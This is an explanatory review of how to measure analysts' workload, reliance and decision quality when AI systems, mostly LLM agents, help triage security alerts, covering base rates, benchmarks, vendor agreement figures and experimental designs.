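# Measuring Analysts' Workload and Decision Quality When AI Helps Triage Alerts

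## What alert triage is and what AI help changes

Alert triage is the first decision on a security alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. An alert is a machine-generated notice that something may be wrong and may need a person's attention. In large organisations, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and handles alerts. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and the analysts who sort them repeat much the same searches. AI systems, recently mostly large language models (LLMs), now do part of that sorting, which has changed how analysts spend their shifts. A model's accuracy figures make it seem easier than it is to establish whether AI has also improved triage decisions.

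### From detection rule to closed ticket

Detection tools monitor network traffic or individual computers and raise an alert when activity matches one of their rules. A central platform, the SIEM (security information and event management), collects the alerts and the logs behind them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts triage the alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work.

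*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert from the SOC of a large university, where two researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts during fourteen months of fieldwork. On 6 July 2026, a computer on the university's network opened an encrypted connection to an address under trycloudflare.com that began with four common words joined by hyphens. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, provides such addresses to let people reach a machine on a private network from outside, but attackers also use them to send commands to infected machines. The detection rule matches the address pattern, so it fires in both cases.

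A Tier 1 analyst claims the ticket from the queue and reads the addresses, ports, times and rule name. The analyst checks the outside address against reputation services such as VirusTotal, which pools the results of dozens of antivirus engines, then searches the SIEM logs for the internal address that was in contact with it at that minute. Because the network assigns internal addresses temporarily, the analyst has to search the lease records to identify the device, and then a device register to find its owner. Each system has its own login and query language. The two researchers found that copying values between browser tabs takes up much of a shift. The judgement itself takes a small fraction of the time.

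To settle the tunnel alert, an analyst needs local knowledge that none of these look-ups provides. Students run their own devices on a university network, and it isn't unusual for one to set up a tunnel. In the field study, an AI assistant labelled 15 alerts from this rule "uncertain", and analysts closed all 15 as benign.

The analyst finishes by writing a short report with the evidence attached, then either closes the ticket or passes it to Tier 2, whose staff can see more of the internal systems. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves on eight tickets in a university SOC. The four they worked by hand before trying an AI took 13 to 18 minutes each.

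### The four outcomes of a decision

Escalating an alert amounts to judging it malicious, and closing it amounts to judging it harmless. Set against the ground truth, meaning the verdict that the scorers treat as correct, each decision is one of four things. A true positive is a real attack judged malicious, and a true negative is a harmless alert judged harmless. A false positive is a harmless alert judged malicious. A false negative, or missed attack, is a real attack judged harmless. (SOC staff also use "false positive" for any harmless alert that a rule has raised.)

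*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) supplies a worked case. It describes a test of AIDA, an LLM-based triage system, on 1,247 alerts, and the published rates work back to these counts:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 218 (true positives) | 7 (false negatives) | 225 |
| Harmless | 12 (false positives) | 1,010 (true negatives) | 1,022 |
| Total | 230 | 1,017 | 1,247 |

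Precision is the share of alerts judged malicious that are real attacks, here 218 of 230, or 94.8%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system judges malicious, here 218 of 225, or 96.9%. Attacks made up 18% of this test set but are far rarer in a working queue, so precision there would be lower even if the system's error rates stayed the same.

Missing a threat does more harm than failing to close a harmless alert. *REFINE* (2026), which presents another LLM triage system, explains that a missed threat leaves an intrusion running undetected, while a harmless alert that nobody closes just stays in the queue. *REFINE* therefore maximises accuracy only on condition that recall equals 1.0, meaning that no threats are missed. That target is demanding, and a system that reaches it on past alerts may not reach it on new ones.

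Other jobs have the same structure. Employees report suspicious emails, and a reviewer decides which are phishing. Bank staff block or release card payments that a fraud model has flagged. Nurses and doctors act on a clinical warning or override it. People have recently begun to allow or stop AI agents' actions that a monitoring system has flagged. The jobs differ in how soon people discover a mistake. A cardholder may notice a fraudulent payment on the next statement, whereas *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a security breach. A SOC can therefore go a long time without learning that an analyst wrongly closed an alert.

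### Where AI enters the work

An AI filter can suppress some alerts before an analyst sees them, without changing the detection rules that raised them. Many filters are trained on past alerts, using each alert's features (its type, source, severity, timing and the importance of the machine) and the decision an analyst made about it. Analysts no longer have to read endless harmless repeats, but someone has to keep the training decisions current and check samples of suppressed alerts to see what the filter is removing. DeepCASE, one of the systems that Ndichu and colleagues review, groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole group at once. Its developers reported that this cut analysts' work by about 90%, though a wrong label now applies to every event in the group. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues put the typical tolerance for filters in production at under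 2% of attacks suppressed.

Ranking keeps every alert in the queue but takes over the choice of which to open next. Without it, Tier 1 analysts choose based on severity, likely impact and whatever context they have. ALERTPRO, a system that *CORTEX* describes, ranks alerts using contextual features and reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Analysts using a ranked queue have a new decision to make, which is where to stop. If a shift gets through 150 alerts and the attack is number 400, the attack receives no decision rather than a wrong one, and a study that scores only opened alerts will not count it.

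The most visible change comes from systems that give a verdict with reasons. The university's assistant, the SOC AI Companion, is an LLM agent that runs a query, uses the result to choose the next one, and finally drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It takes over the look-ups and most of the writing, but the analyst now has to check an investigation they didn't do, which can take as much work as the assistant saves. At first the Companion presented its look-up results as text. Analysts would not accept the text even though it was correct, and one of them insisted on querying every tool again by hand. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the source pages, and analysts kept at least some of them in 90% of the tickets that followed.

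A screenshot proves that a look-up returned a certain result, but not that the result supports the verdict. In the earlier, smaller study by Banstola and colleagues, an alert reported a possible database attack that used a function called REVERSE. The AI cited the matching rule and the VirusTotal detections, judged the alert malicious and recommended isolating the machine. Both pieces of evidence were real, but when the analyst told the AI to examine the actual traffic, the request turned out to be for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name. Checking the AI's reasons therefore includes asking which evidence the draft left out, which requires the analyst to know roughly how the investigation should have gone.

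Analysts seem to treat the AI's evidence separately from its judgement. Six experienced analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion. They kept some or all of its draft text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. These figures can't be used to tell whether the analysts or the Companion was right, because the analysts chose which tickets to bring and no independent reviewer judged the alerts afterwards.

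With automatic closure, the AI closes an alert and no analyst sees it. AACT, which *CORTEX* also describes, imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. Analysts no longer make the decision and cannot catch a bad one at the time. Instead, they supervise the AI by setting which kinds of alert may close without review, auditing a sample of closures, and answering for missed attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an LLM cut the harmless alerts that reached analysts from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the events it received included an attack, and 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks disappeared from the queue entirely. The test covered only 114 alerts over a day and a half, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the losses are too large to be explained by a few unusual cases.

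### How practitioners describe the job now

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, security engineers, managers and red teamers (staff who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses). All had used LLMs, and most worked in Western Europe. The interviews record opinions, not measured performance.

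A majority preferred AI assistance with triage to automation. Few had tried it, so much of what they said about it was expectation. One analyst who had tried it found the models too generic for his customers' systems. A SOC manager had seen an LLM flag the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who does not know the backup schedule. Security chiefs, for whom alert volume is a staffing problem, were keener on automation. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used an LLM to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

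Participants rated five risks of LLMs, and over-reliance ranked highest in almost all the interviews. A few admitted that they did not always verify the output. One manager described what happens once the tool has worked well for a while: "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" An engineer worried that a model that helps prioritise alerts would favour common threats and overlook rare, sophisticated ones. SOC staff had complained for years about harmless alerts, but Thurner and colleagues see the concern shifting towards missed attacks as practitioners delegate more to LLMs.

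Two views in these interviews weaken the case for AI help. A majority wanted LLMs to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people, but this means that analysts still do some of the work that the AI was supposed to take away. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors, although others considered the tools most useful to juniors, many of whom start in Tier 1. The managers of the university SOC were cautious and gave the Companion only to their more experienced analysts. Those analysts liked it. One said that it freed time to go deeper into a ticket, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That remark is consistent with both a good tool and the drift that the manager described, and an interview is not enough to distinguish them.

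### Four things to measure

Workload is the time and mental effort that triage requires of an analyst. Researchers measure it by timing the work, counting alerts, and giving analysts questionnaires such as NASA-TLX.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention or care that occurs when analysts face many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues look for it in the share of alerts that receive no decision, the false positive rate, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift.

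Decision quality is how well analysts separate attacks from harmless alerts. A study has to count missed attacks and false positives separately, because a missed attack does much more harm.

Reliance is how closely an analyst's observed decisions follow the AI's verdicts. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, contributes to over-reliance.

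An improvement in one of these can come with a loss in another. The best of the earlier systems in the AIDA test missed 40.4% of the attacks, or about 91 of the 225. AIDA missed only 3.1%, but to do so it sent more alerts on for investigation (18.4% of the total), which adds work. Most SOCs would probably accept that trade-off, but one with no analyst hours to spare might leave the extra escalations unread and lose part of the gain. No analysts took part in the comparison, so it didn't measure fatigue or reliance. A person who reviewed all 1,017 alerts AIDA closed would encounter about one missed attack per 145 alerts, and only a test with people can show how carefully they check when missed attacks are that rare.

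## Why a more accurate model may not improve triage

When attacks are as rare as one alert in ten thousand, a model can be highly accurate and still be of little use. If analysts review the model's verdicts, the number of attacks that get through also depends on what the analysts catch, and they may catch less when the model is better.

### Rare attacks and the accuracy figure

In a queue of 100,000 alerts that contains 10 attacks, a system that closes every alert is 99.99% accurate, even though it misses every attack. A model with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which means it flags 1% of the harmless alerts, is only 99% accurate but will probably catch all ten attacks. It will also flag about 1,000 harmless alerts, so an analyst who works through the flagged alerts will find about one attack per hundred.

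Axelsson introduced this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test. If the test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is. Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. Cutting its detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising its false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%.

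Axelsson expected that a person facing such a stream of alarms would soon learn to ignore it. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, and reasoned from studies of operators in power stations and factories.

His rates were assumptions, but Yang, Chen and colleagues measured them in a real queue in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024). They matched 115 million network alerts from four years at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois to forensic reports of successful attacks. About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to such an attack, the same rate as in the example above. The rate may differ elsewhere, because the data came from one SOC with nine staff and an unusually open research network.

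The field data also differ from the example, which treats each attack as one alert. In November 2021 an intruder took over a database server at the centre and set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for a single kind of login attempt. A model that flagged only those 1,069 would have 97% recall on this attack, and one that flagged only the rest would have 3%, but either would have given the SOC a chance to find the intruder. Network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined, so no model that triages those alerts could have caught them.

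The base rate also depends on what the scorers count as an attack. At least 27% of the alerts came from attempts that failed, such as scans and password guessing that led nowhere. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Suppose that a model has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate under every definition. Its precision still ranges from 1% to 97%:

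| What counts as an attack | Share of alerts | Accuracy of closing everything | Precision of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (Yang and colleagues) | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Attack-related alerts in the AIDA test | 18% | 82% | 96% |
| Successful and failed attacks (Yang and colleagues) | 27% | 73% | 97% |

Analysts' estimates are close to those in the lower rows. The security vendor Rapid7 (2025) cites a survey in which analysts judged 83% of their alerts to be false positives, which would leave 17% worth their time. Two vendors could therefore advertise the same precision for models of very different quality if one tested on successful attacks and the other on anything suspicious.

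A change in the base rate can reverse the ranking of two systems. On the test set in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, AIDA has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.958. The best of the earlier methods, Direct-Prompt, which makes a few searches and decides in one pass, has 0.744. Direct-Prompt caught only 60% of the attacks, but its published scores imply a single false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts, while AIDA raised 12. If both kept these error rates in the queue with 10 attacks in 100,000 alerts, AIDA would catch nearly all ten attacks and raise about 1,170 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.02. Direct-Prompt would catch six and raise about 100 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.10, though one false alarm in the test is too few to estimate a rate from. A SOC that chose by F1 would pick Direct-Prompt, but most SOCs would still choose AIDA to avoid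 missed attacks.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure because correctly closed alerts dominate the figure but have almost no value. He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different fractions, including false positives divided by all harmless events and false positives divided by all flagged events. For the model with 99% recall, the first is 1% and the second is 99%.

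A model with low precision can still be useful. Erbacher assumes that an analyst reviews 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, reviewing the 1,010 or so flagged alerts would take about 84 hours, while reviewing the whole queue would take more than 8,300. The model therefore saves 99% of the reading, but this helps only if analysts can still recognise ten attacks among a thousand false alarms.

Analysts may become worse at detecting threats when real threats are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as they became rarer. It also describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on a set of alarms with 52% real threats and another on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32% real threats. The group trained on the rarer threats found fewer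 of the real threats in this set and raised more false alarms.

### When analysts review everything

Suppose that analysts review every alert with the model's verdict in front of them, and that they confirm every attack the model flags. The share of attacks that the SOC catches, its joint recall, is then:

joint recall = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

Here *r* is the model's recall and *c* is the share of the model's misses that analysts catch.

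Suppose a SOC faces 100 attacks and its model has a recall of 0.80, so the model misses 20. If analysts catch 80% of those misses, they find 16, and the joint recall is 0.96. The SOC then buys a model with a recall of 0.90, which misses only 10. If analysts now catch 40% of the misses, they find 4, and the joint recall is 0.94. The SOC misses six attacks with the better model, compared with four before. To match the old result, analysts would have to catch 60% of the new model's misses.

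Part of this fall can happen even if analysts stay just as careful. Analysts could spot 16 of the old model's 20 misses. If the new model picks up 10 of those 16, 10 misses remain, and analysts can spot 6 of them. Analysts now catch 60% of the model's misses, down from 80%, and joint recall stays at 0.96 because they were already catching the 10 that the new model picks up.

A fall below 60% must have another cause. Analysts may check less closely because the model has usually been right, as the SOC manager in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues described. They may also lose practice at spotting attacks as the model leaves fewer for them to find. Or the new model may make kinds of mistakes that analysts have not learned to expect. The formula can't distinguish these causes. It only shows that *c* has to be measured again for each new model, because it may have changed.

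*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* illustrates why it matters whether errors overlap, though the second opinions there come from other LLM methods instead of people. Of the 91 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt missed, 65 (71%) were caught by at least one of the four other earlier methods, even though each of the four had a lower F1 score than Direct-Prompt. Escalating every alert that any of the five methods flagged would raise recall from 0.60 to 0.88, but it would also raise the number of false alarms from 1 to 143. The joint-recall formula counts only attacks, so a team could improve its joint recall by escalating almost everything.

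It is also optimistic to assume that analysts confirm every hit. When 99 of every 100 flagged alerts are harmless, some analysts will close the real one too. If *h* is the share of the model's hits that analysts confirm, joint recall becomes *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *c*. A model with higher recall but many more false alarms could lower *h* enough to cancel the gain in recall.

Few SOCs could have analysts read 100,000 alerts. With automatic closure, *c* is zero and joint recall cannot exceed the model's recall. The model's accuracy therefore matters most when it works alone, since people's behaviour can affect the result more when they review its work.

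In 2021, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied the same problem outside security in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, which models a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the problem unaided. Extra accuracy helps a lot on cases where the person accepts the AI's answer, but not on cases the person would have solved anyway. They trained some models to maximise accuracy and others to maximise the expected result of the person and AI together, and found that the most accurate model did not always give the best joint result. The tests used a mathematical model of a person, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

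The evidence from real participants is broader but less specific. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and triage is a decision task. Combining the two tended to help when people alone did better than AI alone, and to hurt when the AI did better.

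On average, people with AI outperformed people alone, which is encouraging for a SOC deciding whether to give its analysts an AI. A SOC that already has a strong model and is deciding whether analysts should keep reviewing its verdicts needs the comparison with the AI alone, and the pooled results suggest that this review may lower accuracy. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before LLM agents that collect their own evidence were common, so the direction of these effects is a better guide to triage than their size.

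### What the benchmarks score

Most published tests of triage systems measure *r* and the false positive rate but leave out the analyst. ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark behind the AIDA results, is one of the more realistic tests. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes how it replays four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM. The system under test receives one alert and has to decide what to search for before it escalates or dismisses the alert, and a program then compares the decision with a hidden label.

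The program reports precision, recall, F1, accuracy and the share of dismissed alerts that are really harmless. This last measure is weak when attacks are rare. In the queue with 10 attacks in 100,000 alerts, a model that missed half the attacks would still be correct in about 99.99% of its dismissals. The program reports time and cost in seconds, tool calls and tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes), which all measure the machine's work. Investigation Load, the share of alerts that the system escalates, comes closest to measuring analysts' work, but it counts an escalation that takes an analyst one minute the same as one that takes an hour.

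The sample also contains few of the cases that make Tier 1 work hard, where one rule fires on both attacks and legitimate activity, as the tunnel rule did at the university. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that fire on failed requests to a web server, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. The comparison is not fair to AIDA, because nobody could write that filter without seeing the labels. Only two of the attack alerts came from the intruder gaining administrator rights on a machine, so a system that missed both would lose less than one percentage point of recall.

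SIABench, another benchmark for LLM agents, gives the agent an alert and a selected recording of network traffic to examine with security tools. This tests whether the agent can interpret evidence that someone has already found. In the field study by Banstola and colleagues, finding evidence took up much of an analyst's shift.

Microsoft's GUIDE is a public dataset of 1.6 million real alerts, grouped into about a million incidents, with the verdicts that analysts gave them. Ndichu and colleagues consider it the largest public collection of its kind. They also note that it doesn't record how long each decision took, which queries the analyst ran, or how important the affected machine was, and that it has less than six months of data for checking whether a model gets worse over time. Because analysts supplied the labels, a model that scores well on GUIDE has learned to decide as analysts did,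 including where they were wrong.

None of the three shows what an analyst decides after seeing the model's verdict. A researcher could not calculate *c* or *h* from any of them, or tell whether an analyst spent less time or effort.

Few studies of AI for alert screening use production or field data. Ndichu and colleagues sorted 87 core studies by the setting of their evidence and found only 9 that did. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 on preliminary evidence such as small synthetic datasets. The nine are six peer-reviewed interventions, two vendor or preprint studies, and Yang and colleagues' measurement of alerts, which tested no AI system. Members of the survey team had co-written four of the nine, though colleagues without that conflict did the sorting. The search for studies closed in April 2026, so the count leaves out any later field studies.

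Even these nine studies contain little about analysts' decisions. The survey's headline results for the six interventions are measures of the model or the queue, such as recall, fewer false positives, or DeepCASE's 90% cut in workload. One of the other studies followed 45 analysts for ten months and classified their 3,090 questions to an LLM, which shows what analysts used it for but not whether it improved their decisions. Only Microsoft's randomised trial of its own product compared people with and without an AI assistant.

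### Agreement with analysts as a measure

Vendors often report how frequently their system reaches the same verdict as human analysts. Stellar Cyber, which sells a platform for SOCs, announced in 2026 that its automatic triage feature had matched human analysts 99.7% of the time during 124 days of customer trials. Such figures can be high for reasons that have little to do with good triage.

It is unclear which alerts the 99.7% agreement rate covers. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, which reprints the company's release, applies the rate to all 138,475 alerts in the trials and adds that the system closed 64% of them as false positives, which would be about 88,600 closures. But Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* gives 8,047 closures and describes them as 64% of the verdicts the software issued, which would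 mean about 12,600 verdicts. The 1,875 escalations in the same article are 15% of 12,600, which matches the release, so 12,600 is probably the right total. Only about 9% of the alerts would then have received a verdict, and the agreement rate could not apply to the rest.

Stellar Cyber's product manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, suggests a possible reason for the gap. By default, the software automatically triages only cases with a critical severity score. If the trials used that setting, the 99.7% covers only the most severe cases and cannot be generalized to the whole queue. This is a guess, because the manual does not describe the trials.

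When nearly all alerts are harmless, an analyst and a model can agree almost all the time by chance. If each closed all but 0.1% of alerts and picked the exceptions at random, they would agree on 99.8%. Chance agreement does not explain Stellar Cyber's figure if the smaller total is right. The software closed 64% of the alerts it judged, escalated 15%, and set the rest aside as informational. Random verdicts in those proportions would agree only about 48% of the time.

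A more likely explanation is that analysts saw the software's verdict first. According to Stellar Cyber, the software classifies alerts "before you review them", and analysts then confirm or override the result. If the trials worked this way and counted every verdict that nobody overrode as agreement, the figure includes verdicts that an analyst accepted at a glance and perhaps some that nobody opened. The manual recommends looking first at alerts marked as real threats or inconclusive. That is a sensible use of limited time, but any missed attacks would be among the alerts marked as false positives. (The manual also advises reviewing those regularly.)

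The university analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues also saw the AI's work before deciding, but they agreed with only 67% of its verdicts. The difference between 67% and 99.7% may reflect how people came to review the verdicts as much as the quality of the two systems.

Even with blind review, the agreement rate would count a shared mistake as a success, such as when an analyst and a model both close an alert for a real attack. A high rate also doesn't rule out missing every attack. In the queue of 100,000 alerts, 99.7% agreement leaves 300 disagreements, which could include all ten attacks.

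CrowdStrike reports that its triage system agrees with the experts in its own managed service more than 98% of the time. It developed the system with that same team and trained it on millions of triage decisions, so some of the agreement may come from the model having learned the team's habits. Elastic reports that the share of correct AI verdicts in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92%, and that analysts now clear most alerts with a single click, though they may be clicking out of habit rather than after a careful check. Elastic kept the same model and changed the information it received, adding investigation guides and the reasons analysts gave for closing past cases. Verdicts can evidently improve a great deal without a better model.

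A vendor can make an accuracy claim more informative by stating how many alerts it covers. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a model set to be 99% precise when it labels a detection as a real threat. At that setting, it identifies 53% of the real threats and gives no confident verdict on the rest. A reader who saw only the 99% figure could overestimate how much of the triage the model can do.

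### What benchmarks are good for

Developers can reasonably reply to these criticisms that benchmarks take little effort to run, that anyone can repeat them, and that without them SOCs would discover bad models only by using those models. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares five methods on the same 1,247 alerts, for a total of 6,235 investigations on a single server. An analyst handling 12 alerts an hour would need about 520 hours to do that many. The analyst also couldn't judge the same alert afresh five times, because they would remember it.

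Benchmarks can also reveal why a system fails. The harness for ALERT-BENCH logs every search. ReAct, a method that uses the result of each search to choose the next, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. It seems to have treated an empty search as evidence that there was no attack. Another method, Self-Refine, reviewed its own decisions and corrected 16 errors, but it also changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones. A trial with analysts might never have exposed faults like these, and developers can fix them before a model handles a live alert.

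The best use of a benchmark depends on how much the model will do alone. Missing 40% of attacks on a benchmark is enough to reject a model that will close alerts automatically, but it is less decisive if analysts will review every alert. If analysts catch 90% of the attacks missed by a model with a recall of 0.60, their joint recall is 0.96. This is as high as that of the first pair in the worked example, though the analysts have far more to do.

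A poor benchmark result is stronger evidence than a good one. Ndichu and colleagues advise readers to treat published scores as upper bounds, since most benchmarks are simpler than a working SOC. A model that fails on the simpler task is unlikely to do better in a real queue. If two models both pass, their scores don't show which will help analysts more, because that depends on how analysts use each one.

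## Choosing the groups, analysts and alerts to compare

To see how analysts use a model, researchers have to watch them triage similar alerts with and without it. Researchers make many of the mistakes that spoil such a study before it starts. Later analysis can't make up for a missing comparison group or a set of alerts on which the model makes no errors.

### Four groups

A full study has four groups. In the first, analysts work alone with their usual tools. In the second, analysts also see the AI's verdicts and reasons. In the third, the order-only group, analysts get the alerts in the AI's order, most suspicious first, but see no verdicts and don't know that an AI sorted the queue. The fourth is the AI alone, which needs no participants because the researchers can run it on the same alerts and score its verdicts.

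| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Analysts with AI against analysts alone | Whether the AI improves the analysts' decisions |
| Analysts with AI against AI alone | Whether the analysts improve on the AI |
| Order only against analysts alone | How much sorting the queue helps |
| Analysts with AI against order only | What the verdicts and reasons add to the sorting |

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared all three groups in a trial of a Microsoft product that judges emails reported as phishing. Bono assigned 52 analysts to work alone, 56 to work with the AI and 59 to the order-only group. Without the order-only group, a gain from opening the attacks first would look like a gain from the AI's explanations, and a SOC might pay for explanations when a sorted queue would have been enough.

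Sorting the queue helps most when analysts can't finish it. Bono's analysts all judged their full 25 emails, so he had to estimate the benefit afterwards by counting only their work on the emails that the AI had flagged. A trial that tests sorting directly needs a queue longer than analysts can finish in the time available.

Researchers often leave out an AI-alone group, although it is the easiest to add. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, but only 171 of them came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. (AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks.) The same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, calls an improvement over people alone "human augmentation" and an improvement over both people and AI "human-AI synergy". Researchers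 can't test for synergy without an AI-alone group. *AutoAnalysis* again found augmentation on average, of about half a standard deviation, but no synergy.

People and AI together can classify alerts more accurately than either alone. In a small user study, *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that picks out the alert details most worth examining. The assistant alone classified 75% of the alerts correctly and people alone 65.4%, but people who saw only the details it had picked reached 86.5%. The percentages imply about 13 participants with four alerts each per condition, so this is weak evidence at best.

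A study can also lack a group of analysts who work without AI. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) gave 24 people four styles of AI explanation and found that accuracy ranged from 65% to 82%. Nobody in the study worked without AI. The results can help a designer choose between explanations, but a SOC manager can't use them to tell whether any of the four is better than having no AI.

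People in the unaided group may also use AI tools of their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the threats to such trials, along with participants who influence one another and vendors who update the model partway through. In a SOC, an analyst without the AI can paste an alert into a public chatbot or ask a colleague who has the tool. Researchers can log what participants open and keep the model at one version. If analysts on a shift talk constantly, assigning whole shifts to a condition is safer, but the study then has far fewer independent units than analysts.

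### The same analysts or different ones

In a between-subject design, each analyst works under one condition, while in a within-subject design, each works under all of them. Researchers using a within-subject design compare each analyst's results across conditions, so differences in skill between analysts have little effect on the comparison. They therefore need fewer participants, which matters when those participants are professionals with shifts to cover. But practice, tiredness and habits carry over from one condition to the next.

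Counterbalancing spreads these effects across the conditions by varying their order. With two conditions, half the analysts start with each. With three, a Latin square gives the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so every condition comes first, second and third equally often.

*ContextBuddy* also had a condition in which people could add back details the assistant had left out. Their accuracy was 65.4%, no better than for people working alone. This condition always came last because the researchers did not want participants to know about the option earlier. The extra details may have confused participants, but they had also worked for about 40 minutes by then and may have been tired. The design can't separate these two explanations.

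In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) describe a counterbalanced study of three interfaces. They planned for 40 participants, with 25 graduate students standing in for analysts and 15 practitioners from a company. After an orientation of five to eight minutes, each participant would triage a fixed set of alerts, escalating or closing each one without feedback on whether the decision was right.

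Every participant would use all three interfaces. The baseline shows only the model's predicted label. The "misaligned" interface shows the model's raw confidence, which can be far from the true probability of an attack. The "aligned" interface shows a corrected probability, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation that accounts for the greater harm of missing an attack. A Latin square sets the order of the interfaces. Each interface shows the same alerts, reshuffled.

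Chowdhury and Tanvir left this study to future work, citing limits on resources and ethics review. The results in their article come from a simulation.

The protocol has three limitations that anyone reusing it may want to address. Analysts see the model's label even in the baseline, so the study has no condition in which they work without AI. The aligned interface differs from the misaligned one in several ways, so a better result would not show which difference helped. The three Latin-square orders are also unbalanced, because A comes directly before B in two of them but never directly after it. Using all six possible orders would fix this.

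The repeated alerts are a harder problem. By the last block, a participant has already seen every alert twice. Someone who remembers closing an alert may close it again without examining it, which makes the interfaces seem more alike than they are. Reshuffling the alerts doesn't stop participants from remembering distinctive ones. Memory can also favour the baseline. A participant who begins with the aligned interface may remember its recommendation when the alert returns in the baseline, but the baseline gives no recommendation to carry over in the other direction. The baseline therefore gains more from being second than the aligned interface does, so counterbalancing can't cancel the effect.

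Radiologists have dealt with memory bias for decades, because they often compare imaging methods by showing readers the same patients' scans twice. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 such experiments and found 68 in which memory could have affected the result. In 15 of these, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader. Experiments commonly left a gap between sessions, with a median of 14 days. Haygood and colleagues cite research in which readers still recognised images slightly better than chance after a few days, but had no conscious memory of them after 50 days.

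*Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* combines several precautions. Nine readers saw the scans first without a computer aid and later with it, and nine did the reverse. The sessions were more than 30 days apart, and each reader saw the patients in a different random order. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, the researchers waited more than six months between sessions. A SOC study could do the same, but some analysts would change jobs in that time, and the AI might be out of date. It is also unclear how well the radiology intervals would suit a SOC study, since an odd domain name may be easier to remember than a scan.

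For most SOC studies, it is better never to show an analyst the same alert twice. *ContextBuddy* used three sets of four alerts, matched so that each alert had a close counterpart in the other sets. Researchers can then rotate the sets so that each one appears under every condition but each analyst sees it only once. If they have to repeat alerts, they can at least check whether the result holds in each analyst's first block, where memory of the alerts can't have affected it. In Chowdhury and Tanvir's design, that check would leave 13 or 14 people per interface.

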